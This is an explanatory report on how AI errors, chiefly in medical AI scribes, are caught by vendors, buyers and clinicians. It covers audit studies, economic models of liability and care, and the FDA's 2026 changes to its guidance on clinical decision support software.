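# Who is responsible for catching AI errors when regulation is light

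## Where an AI error can be caught, and what responsibility means

Doctors, lawyers, auditors and other licensed professionals use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, summarise records and recommend decisions. These tools make mistakes, which can put the wrong drug in a patient's record or a non-existent case in a court filing if nobody notices them. Three parties can catch these mistakes: the vendor (the company that develops or sells the tool), the buyer (the hospital, firm or agency that puts it into use) and the professional user (the licensed person who works with the output and signs the result). How much each has to do depends partly on regulators. The United States cut the duties on vendors in 2026, while European Union law gives duties to both vendors and buyers.

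Most of the evidence on who catches which AI errors comes from medicine. Much of the recent evidence concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for a doctor to correct and sign.

### A missing allergy

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the draft note recorded a prescription and left out the allergy status. Failures with allergies and medication lists were the largest group in the audit, with about 47 distinct errors from 33 consultations.

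Suppose the patient answered "penicillin," the clinic belongs to a hospital, and a month later a colleague who has never met the patient prescribes from the note. The omission can be caught at four points before the colleague prescribes.

The vendor can catch the error in testing, before release. It can run the scribe over thousands of consultations whose contents it knows, count how often an allergy goes missing, and change the software if that happens too often. Some vendors publish such evaluations, but none that Fox and colleagues reviewed included the full method. The results depend heavily on what counts as an error. One vendor reported a 90.2% capture rate but counted only major or critical missing information as a defect. Fox and colleagues also had the same AI model review candidate errors in 115 notes twice, first telling it to reject any complaint it could defensibly reject, then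 telling it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error was 28% under the first instruction and 97% under the second.

The hospital can find the omission when it tests the tool before buying. In Ontario, evaluators caught errors in such tests, but the province's purchasing agency approved the vendors anyway. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the agency gave every bidding scribe vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators read the resulting notes. Of the 20 vendors the agency later approved, 12 had produced notes with the wrong drug, and 17 had missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, compared with 159 for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy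 and still win approval. That scoring was a mistake even if the tools have since improved. Participants in a discussion at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, noted that the findings cover tools in use through summer 2025 and that the tools change fast, so the results are a limited guide to today's scribes.

A buyer can test an AI tool without taking up much staff time. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its draft notes, usually on the day of the visit. The median rating took 38 seconds. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the drafts left out something the physician would have included, and 5.3% contained an error that could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. The physicians were volunteers judging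 notes of their own visits, so another hospital should expect different figures.

The doctor who held the consultation can catch the missing allergy when reading the draft. Everyone counts on this check, and it is a good one for this error because the doctor heard the answer. It is harder to establish how carefully doctors read. In the Davis pilot, the vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 14.9% of them unchanged. Some of those notes were presumably fine, since the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which is hard to explain by differences between patients alone.

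After the doctor signs the note, the hospital or the vendor can still find the error by monitoring the tool in use. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, could leave in the scribe's app. The 470 physicians left 467 comments over 50,123 encounters, and 415 of the physicians left none. The largest group of safety-related comments concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions. A doctor who notices a missing allergy and types it in without leaving a comment gives the monitors nothing to count, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a tool is accurate.

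Patients sometimes act as an unofficial check. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes accounts from patients who found errors that professionals had missed. In a case from The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, the scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was wrongly informed of nerve damage. Healthwatch England cautions that it is unclear whether scribes produce more errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

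### Three senses of "responsible"

When people ask who was responsible for the missing allergy, they may mean who had a duty to look for it, who could have detected it, or who has to pay for the harm. These can be different parties.

The person who signs a document is usually responsible for checking it. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, says staff must check an AI scribe's notes for accuracy before adding them to the record and are responsible for keeping the record correct. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, in which cardiologists describe their own clinic's use of a scribe, also holds clinicians fully responsible for whatever they sign.

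Who can catch an error depends on the error. The doctor in the room could have caught the missing allergy, but a colleague reading the note a month later could not have caught it from the note alone. Other errors are hard for any single doctor to detect. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gives the example of an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had picked up features of that hospital's surroundings. A radiologist who reads one film at a time has little chance of noticing this, but a hospital has a good chance if it compares the tool's results with its own diagnoses over several hundred films. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises Price's wider argument that federal rules and hospital procedures both end up relying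 on the clinician at the bedside, and that most clinicians lack the time or the expertise to evaluate an AI tool. Any doctor knows what a penicillin allergy means, but the one in the room may not have the minute needed to compare the draft with memory.

Liability is the obligation to pay for harm. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, told Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most US states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. The American Medical Association objects to leaving the whole burden on physicians and wants accountability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

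In the penicillin case, the doctor has the duty to check, the vendor may hold the best statistics on how often allergies are left out, and the hospital or its insurer may pay. Such splits are not always a fault, since insurance exists to separate the person who errs from the party who pays. They are dangerous when someone has a duty but not the ability to carry it out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose dividing oversight into layers: someone who corrects single outputs as they appear, developers who watch the system's behaviour over many cases and retrain it, and compliance staff who enforce rules and contracts.

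### Two kinds of mistake, two rates

A professional who relies on an AI tool can make an error of commission, by following output that is wrong, or an error of omission, by missing something the tool failed to flag. Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop the drug, but the AI scribe's note read "Continue tacrolimus". A doctor who renewed the prescription because of that note would be making an error of commission. A doctor who prescribed penicillin because the note left out the patient's allergy to it would be making an error of omission.

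Small differences in the draft can change a mistake from one kind to the other. In a test of a scribe that used video as well as sound, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, the software recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known". Anyone who relies on that entry is following a false statement, whereas a blank field might at least prompt a question. Studies of scribes also apply the same two terms to the software's own output, using "commission" for content it got wrong and "omission" for content it left out. A count of omissions in that sense does not measure what a reviewer went on to miss.

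Readers can sometimes spot wrong text because it makes no sense. The cardiologists' Dutch-language scribe once turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun, and few doctors would sign a note that said so. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. AI checkers have the same difficulty. Fox and colleagues cite a companion study that tested how well AI models could tell faulty notes from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. Human reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves.

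The error rate is the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong in a way that matters for the task. The catch rate is the share of those errors that a reviewer notices and corrects before they take effect. How many errors get through depends on both, but most scribe studies measure only the error rate. The 5.3% of Davis drafts with a potentially serious mistake is an error rate. The catch rate cannot be calculated from the 14.9% of notes that physicians left unedited, because nobody established which of those notes contained errors. Fox and colleagues also did not measure what a signing clinician would have caught.

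### What light regulation changes

Regulation is light when regulators examine few or no tools before sale, vendors have few duties to disclose how their tools perform, and the state relies on professional rules and the courts to deal with errors. Vendors may then test their tools thoroughly or hardly at all, and buyers may have no easy way to tell which.

When regulation is light, the duty to check for AI errors moves to someone else. In Great Britain, as Fox and colleagues describe the position in 2026, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device if a clinician reviews the summary, so the vendor's exemption depends on the clinician's review. NHS England also expects an organisation that adopts a scribe, such as a hospital, to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit its own notes.

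Assigning a duty does not ensure that anyone performs it. Fortune (2025) reported on a British tool in a low-risk category that required a clinician to review the output before it entered a patient's record. A false diagnosis still entered the record. Heavier regulation would also have relied on a human reviewer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Heavier regulation can, however, add earlier checks so that fewer errors reach the reviewer.

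### How often current models err

Better models have not yet removed the need to catch errors. The strongest models of late 2026 are very accurate on a single attempt, but noticeably less so when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5, further down the ranking, fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

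These percentages can't be used to estimate a scribe's error rate, because the test has nothing to do with medicine, the researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The pattern of failure applies to scribes better than the numbers do. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have been right sixteen times in a row only about 70% of the time. It managed this 92.4% of the time because its failures were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts, and the rest from questions that it answered correctly only some of the time.

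A vendor or buyer can find a repeatable failure by testing, if the test includes the right case. A single test may not reveal an intermittent failure. A tester may run the penicillin consultation, see the allergy in the note and pass the tool, but the next run of the same consultation may omit the allergy. Repeated tests would show how often that happens. Someone still has to check a particular patient's note to learn whether the allergy is missing from it.

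## How much a check is worth, and who should make it

A doctor who reads every draft spends time on all of them to find the few that are wrong. If a tool produces N outputs with error rate e, and its reviewers have a catch rate of d, the number of errors that get through is

N × e × (1 − d).

Suppose a hospital's doctors sign 10,000 AI drafts a year, 5% contain an error, and the doctors catch 60% of those errors. (These figures are invented.) Of the 500 faulty drafts, the doctors correct 300 and sign 200. The hospital could cut the 200 to 100 by getting the vendor to halve the error rate to 2.5%, or by raising the doctors' catch rate to 80%. Since the result is the same, the hospital should take whichever step costs less.

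Now suppose the vendor improves the tool until only 1% of drafts contain an error. Doctors who rarely find a mistake tend to read less closely, so suppose also that their catch rate falls to 30%. Of the 100 faulty drafts, 70 get through. That is down from 200, but only 40 would have got through if the doctors had still caught 60%. At two minutes per draft, the doctors still spend about 333 hours a year reading, but they now catch one error every 11 hours instead of one every 67 minutes.

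### When checking is worth the time

Whether 11 hours is too long depends on how much harm an uncaught error does. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents: review an item if q < 1 − r − c/L. Here q is the probability that the item is right, r the probability that it is still wrong after review, c the cost of reviewing it and L the loss from an error. If e is the probability that the item is wrong and d the probability that review catches the error, then q = 1 − e and r = e × (1 − d). The rule then simplifies to reviewing an item when the review costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, or c < e × d × L.

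In the hospital example, reading the drafts is worthwhile at first if the average uncaught error is worse than losing 67 minutes of a doctor's time. After the tool improves, the error has to be worse than losing 11 hours. Missing a penicillin allergy can easily be worse than that, so it makes sense to check the allergies on every note. Addresses can go unchecked because a misspelt street name is never that serious. The rule is a simplification, since reviewers also cause delays and sometimes introduce mistakes.

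Checking only the riskiest line can be worthwhile when a full check is not. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI drafts with planted errors. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that break-even point. Yet a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, because the reviewer picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. By the same arithmetic, one lookup is worthwhile at any error rate above about 1.6%. The 32% is a rough figure from 25 faulty drafts and one AI model, but a doctor short of time could do something similar by going straight to the medication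 list.

Vendors can also make checking easier. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, whether a tool is worth using may depend more on how much work it takes to check its output than on how often it makes errors. A clerk can compare a number with its source form in seconds, so a tool that extracts numbers saves time even if someone checks all of them. A tool that makes difficult judgements saves little time if checking each one takes nearly as long as making it. Buyers should therefore ask whether the tool signals when it is likely to be wrong, and whether a reader can trace its citations.

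A hospital might instead add an automated checker and rely less on its doctors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models the chance of catching an error as Φ(b√I − a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the size of the error, and I is the total evidence from human skill, automated checking and other sources. The term a depends on how many false alarms the hospital tolerates. Without a limit on false alarms, a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every draft.

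A reviewer's skill matters more when the checker breaks down. In this example, which again uses invented figures, b = 1, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and the evidence is 3 from a skilled reviewer, 5 from the checker and 1 from elsewhere. Together, the skilled reviewer and the checker catch 91% of errors. If the reviewer loses all skill, the catch rate falls to 79%, a drop that might seem small enough to accept in exchange for less training. But if the checker then breaks down, the unskilled reviewer catches 26% of errors, while a skilled one would have caught 64%.

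### When both sides can take care

The hospital example assumes that someone picks the cheapest combination of better software and closer reading. In practice the vendor decides how much to test, the user decides how closely to read, and each looks mainly at its own costs. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly with traffic accidents in mind. The socially best outcome is the one that minimises

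x + y + p(x, y)H,

where x is what the vendor spends on care, y is what the user spends on care, p(x, y) is the probability of harm given both, and H is the size of the harm. More spending by either side makes harm less likely.

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, works through an example in which an accident causes a harm of 100. His parties are drivers and cyclists, but the numbers work equally well for a vendor and a professional user whose mistakes hurt a patient.

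| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| User only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Vendor only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

If only the user pays for harm, the vendor has no financial reason to spend on care. The user spends 2 to reduce expected payments from 15 to 12, for a total cost of 14. If only the vendor pays, it spends 3 to reduce expected payments from 15 to 10, the user doesn't bother to check, and the total is 13. If each pays when careless, both take care, and the total is 11, the lowest available. A vendor that saved its 3 would face expected payments of 12, and a user who saved 2 would face 10. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, was the first to prove that rules of this kind lead both sides to take the right amount of care. Real doctors also care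 about their patients and their reputations, so they would not stop checking merely because the vendor paid.

The case for making both sides take care is weaker if a check removes a fixed share of the remaining errors, as in the formula at the start. In Shavell's table, the user's care prevents more harm when the vendor is careful (4) than when the vendor is careless (3). If the user's care instead always removed a fifth of the harm, the chance of harm with both sides careful would be 8% rather than 6%, and the total cost would be 13, no better than if only the vendor took care.

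Making each side pay when it is careless also requires courts to recognise carelessness. A court can see whether a doctor opened a draft and signed it, but not how attentively the doctor read it. A doctor who pays only when a court finds carelessness therefore has more reason to sign the draft than to read it closely. Doctors who are unsure what a court will accept may also do too much of what is easy to prove. In Shavell's example, a doctor orders a redundant electrocardiogram because a court might not believe that the doctor had listened to the patient's heart.

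Courts have similar trouble judging vendors, because a court can rarely tell whether more research would have produced a safer design. A vendor that pays for every harm has a reason to do that research anyway. So if the main problem is hidden weaknesses in the software, there is a good case for making the vendor pay regardless of fault, with an exception when the user was careless.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

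*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests putting the cost of accidents on the party that "can most cheaply avoid them". If a vendor can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and a hospital can prevent it by spending 20, it would be wasteful for both to spend. Making the vendor pay for the loss gives it a reason to spend the 10.

Who can most easily prevent an AI error depends on the error. If a scribe drops an allergy whenever patients phrase their answer in a certain way, the vendor can fix the fault once for everyone, whereas doctors would spend about 2,800 hours checking a million notes for an extra ten seconds each. A hospital is better placed to notice when an X-ray algorithm fails only on that hospital's patients. The doctor who stopped the tacrolimus can correct the scribe's "Continue" in a few seconds.

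When nobody knows who could avoid a harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would put its cost on whoever can most easily bargain with the others to shift it if that choice turns out to be wrong. For AI tools that is probably the vendor or the hospital, because they already negotiate a contract with each other. Patients and most doctors have no such contract with the vendor.

Shavell warns that the cheapest-avoider principle can mislead when both sides should take precautions. If the vendor pays for all the losses because its precautions are cheaper, the user loses the incentive to add a check that would also be worth its cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to systems with many suppliers and argues that any party with no exposure to losses will invest too little in preventing them. It also argues that, under current rules, the person who approves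 the final step can be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

### Whether contracts and prices can fix a bad allocation

If the law puts the cost on the wrong party, the vendor and the buyer might correct this themselves. A hospital could refuse to pay full price for an AI scribe whose vendor accepts no liability, or pay extra if the vendor promises to cover losses.

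Shavell shows how this works when buyers know the risks. Suppose a product costs 10 to make, and spending 2 more on care reduces the buyer's expected losses from 9 to 3. The careless manufacturer can charge 10, but its product costs the buyer 19 once expected losses are included. The careful manufacturer charges 12, for a total of 15. Informed buyers choose the careful manufacturer even if no court would make either manufacturer pay for the losses. They would also agree to warranties in which each side covers the failures it can best prevent.

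Calabresi and Melamed point out that the general version of this argument requires perfect knowledge and no obstacles to negotiation, which nobody assumes in practice. With AI tools, the most serious obstacle is hidden error rates. If a hospital cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one, the careful vendor cannot charge more, so spending on better testing only reduces its profit. Business buyers usually know more than consumers, and a large one could find out the error rates. Fox and colleagues spent only about $530 on AI model calls to audit their 565 scribe notes, although recording the consultations took longer. A small clinic would struggle to do the same for every product on the market. Buyers also have to act on what they learn, which Ontario's purchasing agency largely failed to do.

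Unequal bargaining power does less damage than one might expect if buyers know the risks. By Shavell's reasoning, buyers will pay less for a product that they expect to cause them losses, so even a monopolist wants to keep those losses down along with its other costs. It would rather make the product safe and charge too much for it. Unequal power does more damage when the weaker party bears the losses and has no say in the terms.

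Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models an online clinic that decides what share of the losses its doctors bear. A doctor can quickly confirm the AI's diagnosis, which is right 90% of the time, or make an independent diagnosis, which is right 95% of the time. An error costs 2,000, so an independent diagnosis reduces the expected loss by 100, and Xiao values the extra effort it takes at 60. A doctor who bears the whole loss therefore makes the effort, but one who bears 40% would save only 40 by doing so and confirms the AI's diagnosis instead.

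The doctors diagnose independently only if they bear more than 60% of the loss, but the clinic's costs are lowest when they bear 40%. Better AI makes doctors harder to motivate. If the AI were right 92% of the time, an independent diagnosis would prevent an expected loss of only 60, and even a doctor who bore all of that loss would gain nothing from the effort. Xiao chose the figures so that both kinds of behaviour would appear in the model, so they don't show what share real doctors would need to bear.

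Finally, a party with few assets can ignore any part of a loss that it could never cover. Suppose that, in Shavell's table, only the vendor is liable and it has assets of 40. Care would cost 3 but reduce its expected payments only from 6 to 4, and it would need assets of at least 60 for care to be worthwhile. If it were liable only when careless, assets of 25 would be enough, because taking care would then remove its liability entirely. Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets, regulate insurance or impose safety rules directly. A contract between the vendor and the hospital would help little, because the vendor could not pay what it had promised.

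Economists and lawyers disagree about how much product liability adds to market pressure. Hylton (2013) cites a study by Polinsky and Shavell that found the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and a reply by Goldberg and Zipursky defending it. The sceptical view seems to apply poorly to AI tools with hidden error rates, because market pressure works only on risks that buyers can see.

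### How large a promise to pay can be

A firm that promises to pay when its work fails gives clients some evidence that it checks the work, because the promise would be expensive for a firm that doesn't. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) examines how large the promised payments can be. It models firms that sell AI-produced expert work, such as audits or X-ray readings, and claim that a competent person can step in when the AI is wrong. The payments are damages agreed in a contract, not fines from a regulator.

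Bauer assumes that clients cannot tell from the work whether the human oversight is real, and that only a promise to pay for failures can certify it. The promise has to exceed the client's loss, because the client cannot always prove that the work was at fault. The firm must promise 1 ÷ (θ(1 − s)) times the loss, where θ is the basic chance of proving a failure and s measures how far the AI that verifies the work shares the errors of the AI that produced it. Bauer sets θ at 0.78 for a remote X-ray reading. If s is 0.4, the firm must promise about 2.1 times the loss.

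The promise is limited by what the firm can pay and what courts will enforce. American contract law ties agreed damages to the actual or anticipated loss, so Bauer sets them at one times the loss. At that level, no promise in the model can certify human oversight, because proof is never certain. English courts can enforce more if the clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes they would enforce four times the loss if they accepted maintaining human oversight as such an interest, and otherwise only the loss itself.

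The model also assumes that courts accept the interest only in cases where the promise would work at the multiple businesses expect courts to enforce. This makes expectations self-fulfilling. If businesses currently expect a multiple of m, the next expected multiple is 1 + 3F(m), where F(m) is the share of cases in which m is large enough for the promise to work. For England, an expected multiple above 1.77 rises to 4, where promises can certify oversight, and one below 1.77 falls to 1, where they certify nothing. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough, leaving firms unable to pay 1.77 times the loss, the multiple would fall to 1 and stay there even after the cover returned.

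The English result depends on a legal step that no court has taken, and Bauer acknowledges that a single ruling the other way would put England in the same position as the United States. The figure of four comes from a case in which English courts upheld a default interest rate four times the standard rate, but the case does not show that four is the maximum. Bauer calibrated the other figures from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from data, and the tipping point ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2 under other assumptions. Firms could also avoid the limit by writing the promise as a price adjustment, which the English rule on penalties does not cover. Computer-checked proofs support the logic of the self-fulfilling expectations, but not the legal assumptions. The paper discloses that Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy.

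A promise to pay is one way to certify oversight, but a client could also plant known errors in a sample of drafts and count how many the firm's reviewers catch, much as *Counting the Bandages* did with its AI reviewer.

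## What United States regulators require of vendors before sale

A buyer that cannot judge a tool cannot always rely on a regulator to have done so. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software, and reviews many of them before sale. If a vendor's software does not count as a device, the vendor can sell it without showing the FDA any evidence that it works. Decision support software gives a professional a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Whether the FDA reviews it before sale depends partly on whether the law counts it as a device.

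### Four conditions for skipping review

Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
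2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

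The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance. It published the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January.

The first two conditions are about what goes into the software. A program that looks for tumours in a scan is a device, but one that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The third condition excludes software for patients from the exemption, so an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose is a device.

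The fourth condition exempts the vendor from the regulator's check because the doctor is supposed to be able to do the checking. The FDA recommends that the vendor tell clinicians what the software is for, what patient data it needs, roughly how it works, what data its developers relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient.

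The FDA does not examine an exempt tool's error rate because it expects doctors to catch the errors, but it does not examine how often they do so either. A vendor has to design the software so that a doctor could review its reasoning, and the FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether the design succeeds. According to a footnote in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the health secretary can still bring software back under the device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but someone has to discover the problem first.

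How much a doctor can check also depends on the kind of output. If the software recommends a drug based on a named guideline, the doctor can read the guideline and decide whether it fits the patient. If the software puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 12%, the doctor can see that it used blood pressure and smoking history, but can't tell from those whether the right figure is 8% or 20%. Checking the figure takes validation studies on similar patients, and the doctor may have only the vendor's summary of them.

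A doctor also cannot review what is missing from the record. Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and a second tool then recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The second tool's reasoning would look sound. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has raised similar cases, in which a plausible recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

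The scribe may well escape FDA review too, under a separate exemption for administrative support software. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has previously put some software that helps with clinical documentation in this category. It is unclear how many documentation tools that covers.

### What changed in January 2026

The January guidance replaced a version from September 2022. The table compares the two versions, using Covington's analysis and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

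| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | The FDA leaves some scores alone, such as long-term heart risk |
| Time-critical decisions | A device, under the condition on recommendations | Still a device, now mainly under the condition on independent review |
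| Automation bias | Discussed under the condition on recommendations | Discussed under the condition on independent review |
| Explanation to the clinician | Plain-language account of inputs, logic or methods, data and validation | Similar topics, but a summary of the general approach may do, with the most relevant details first |

Some software recommends one approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. In 2022 the FDA considered such software a medical device because it gave only one recommendation. The agency no longer regulates it, but would if the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

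Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and alerts staff was a device under the 2022 guidance and still is. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, told an FDA webinar that this is because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. The line between the two tools is not entirely clear. Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, points out in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements* that choosing an antibiotic for a hospital patient can also be urgent.

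The antibiotic software still fails the condition on recommendations, so it is not exempt by law. The FDA has only decided not to act on the failure, and as Gonzalez and Newberger observe, this lets the agency change its mind later. A vendor that builds a business on the policy takes the risk that it will.

Covington also notes that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. In practice the vendor makes that judgement first, and the software can get it wrong. If three antibiotics were reasonable, a list might have prompted the doctor to compare them, but a single name would not. The old rule had its own problem, since it seemed to require a list even when a patient had only one sensible option, and adding poor options would hardly have made anyone safer.

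The FDA says that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information. Moving this discussion from one condition to another has little practical effect, since software that fails any of the four conditions is a device, but it makes the agency's reasoning clearer. The FDA accepts that clinicians without enough time cannot be expected to check the software's output, but it applies this reasoning only to urgent decisions. A doctor halfway through a full clinic can have just as little time to check a routine prescription.

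*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. It adds that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The complaint about the citation is fair, but it isn't evidence that doctors are immune to the bias.

Lawyers disagree about how much the January guidance matters. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review, while Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington is right about software that reads images, advises patients or handles emergencies, for which the review requirements have barely changed. But the requirements have loosened considerably for software that produces single recommendations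 or risk scores, as generative AI tools that answer doctors' questions often will.

### The argument over the lighter line

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" and that the agency should get out of the way of tools that doctors find useful. Besides lowering vendors' costs, the changes could benefit doctors and patients. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) cites a warning from Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, that developers might limit what their products could do to avoid device regulation. If so, the 2022 guidance made some tools less useful without making them more accurate. Review also takes time, and patients meanwhile go without a tool that might have helped them.

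Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated. They ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

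In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026), who study clinical AI at the University of Maryland, expect many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories to reach clinics without FDA vetting. They think the tools could give patients better advice at little or no cost, but they are concerned about two gaps in what is known about safety.

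One gap is AI that acts on its own and calls a human only for difficult cases. The human can step in only if the AI identifies a case as difficult, and Goodman and Morgan say AI is much worse at expressing uncertainty than at solving diagnostic problems. Developers could train it to be more cautious, but they may have little reason to without pressure from a regulator.

The other gap concerns how an AI's findings are presented to a doctor. The FDA wants recommendations to be traceable to their sources, but that does not settle how much the doctor should see. An important diagnosis can be overlooked in a long list or left off a short one, and a long list can also lead to needless tests. Goodman and Morgan want trials of how doctors respond to different designs. They add that companies will own much of the data, so researchers will depend on those companies to share it.

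The January guidance covers software for professionals, so part of the worry about autonomous AI does not really stem from it. Software that advises patients directly is still a device, but the FDA has to enforce that. Ranji observed in January that the agency had not yet sought to regulate Doctronic, a chatbot that Utah was allowing to renew prescriptions in a pilot programme. The criticism of hand-offs is harder to answer, because the exemption assumes that a doctor who receives an explanation can use it to find mistakes. Whether that is true depends on design details that the FDA does not test.

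### How much evidence authorised devices have

FDA review guarantees less than many buyers may suppose. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them not generative, MedTech Dive reports. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public records on 903 of them. Just over half had a reported clinical performance study, and only 12 (1.3% of the 903) had a randomised one.

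Randomised trials can test the software and the doctor together. If half of the doctors in a trial use the tool and half do not, the difference in their patients' results reflects both the tool's errors and the doctors' success in catching them. A study that runs software over old scans measures only the software's error rate. Such a study may be enough for a program that measures the size of a heart chamber, and requiring a trial for every such program would delay useful products for little gain. But relying on these studies means that a hospital buying an authorised device will usually know more about how often the software errs than about how often its doctors will notice.

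### The 2026 consultation on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. These devices are hard to review because users can type in almost anything and the answers vary. The agency stresses on its web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing a change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 of them in *GenAI*.

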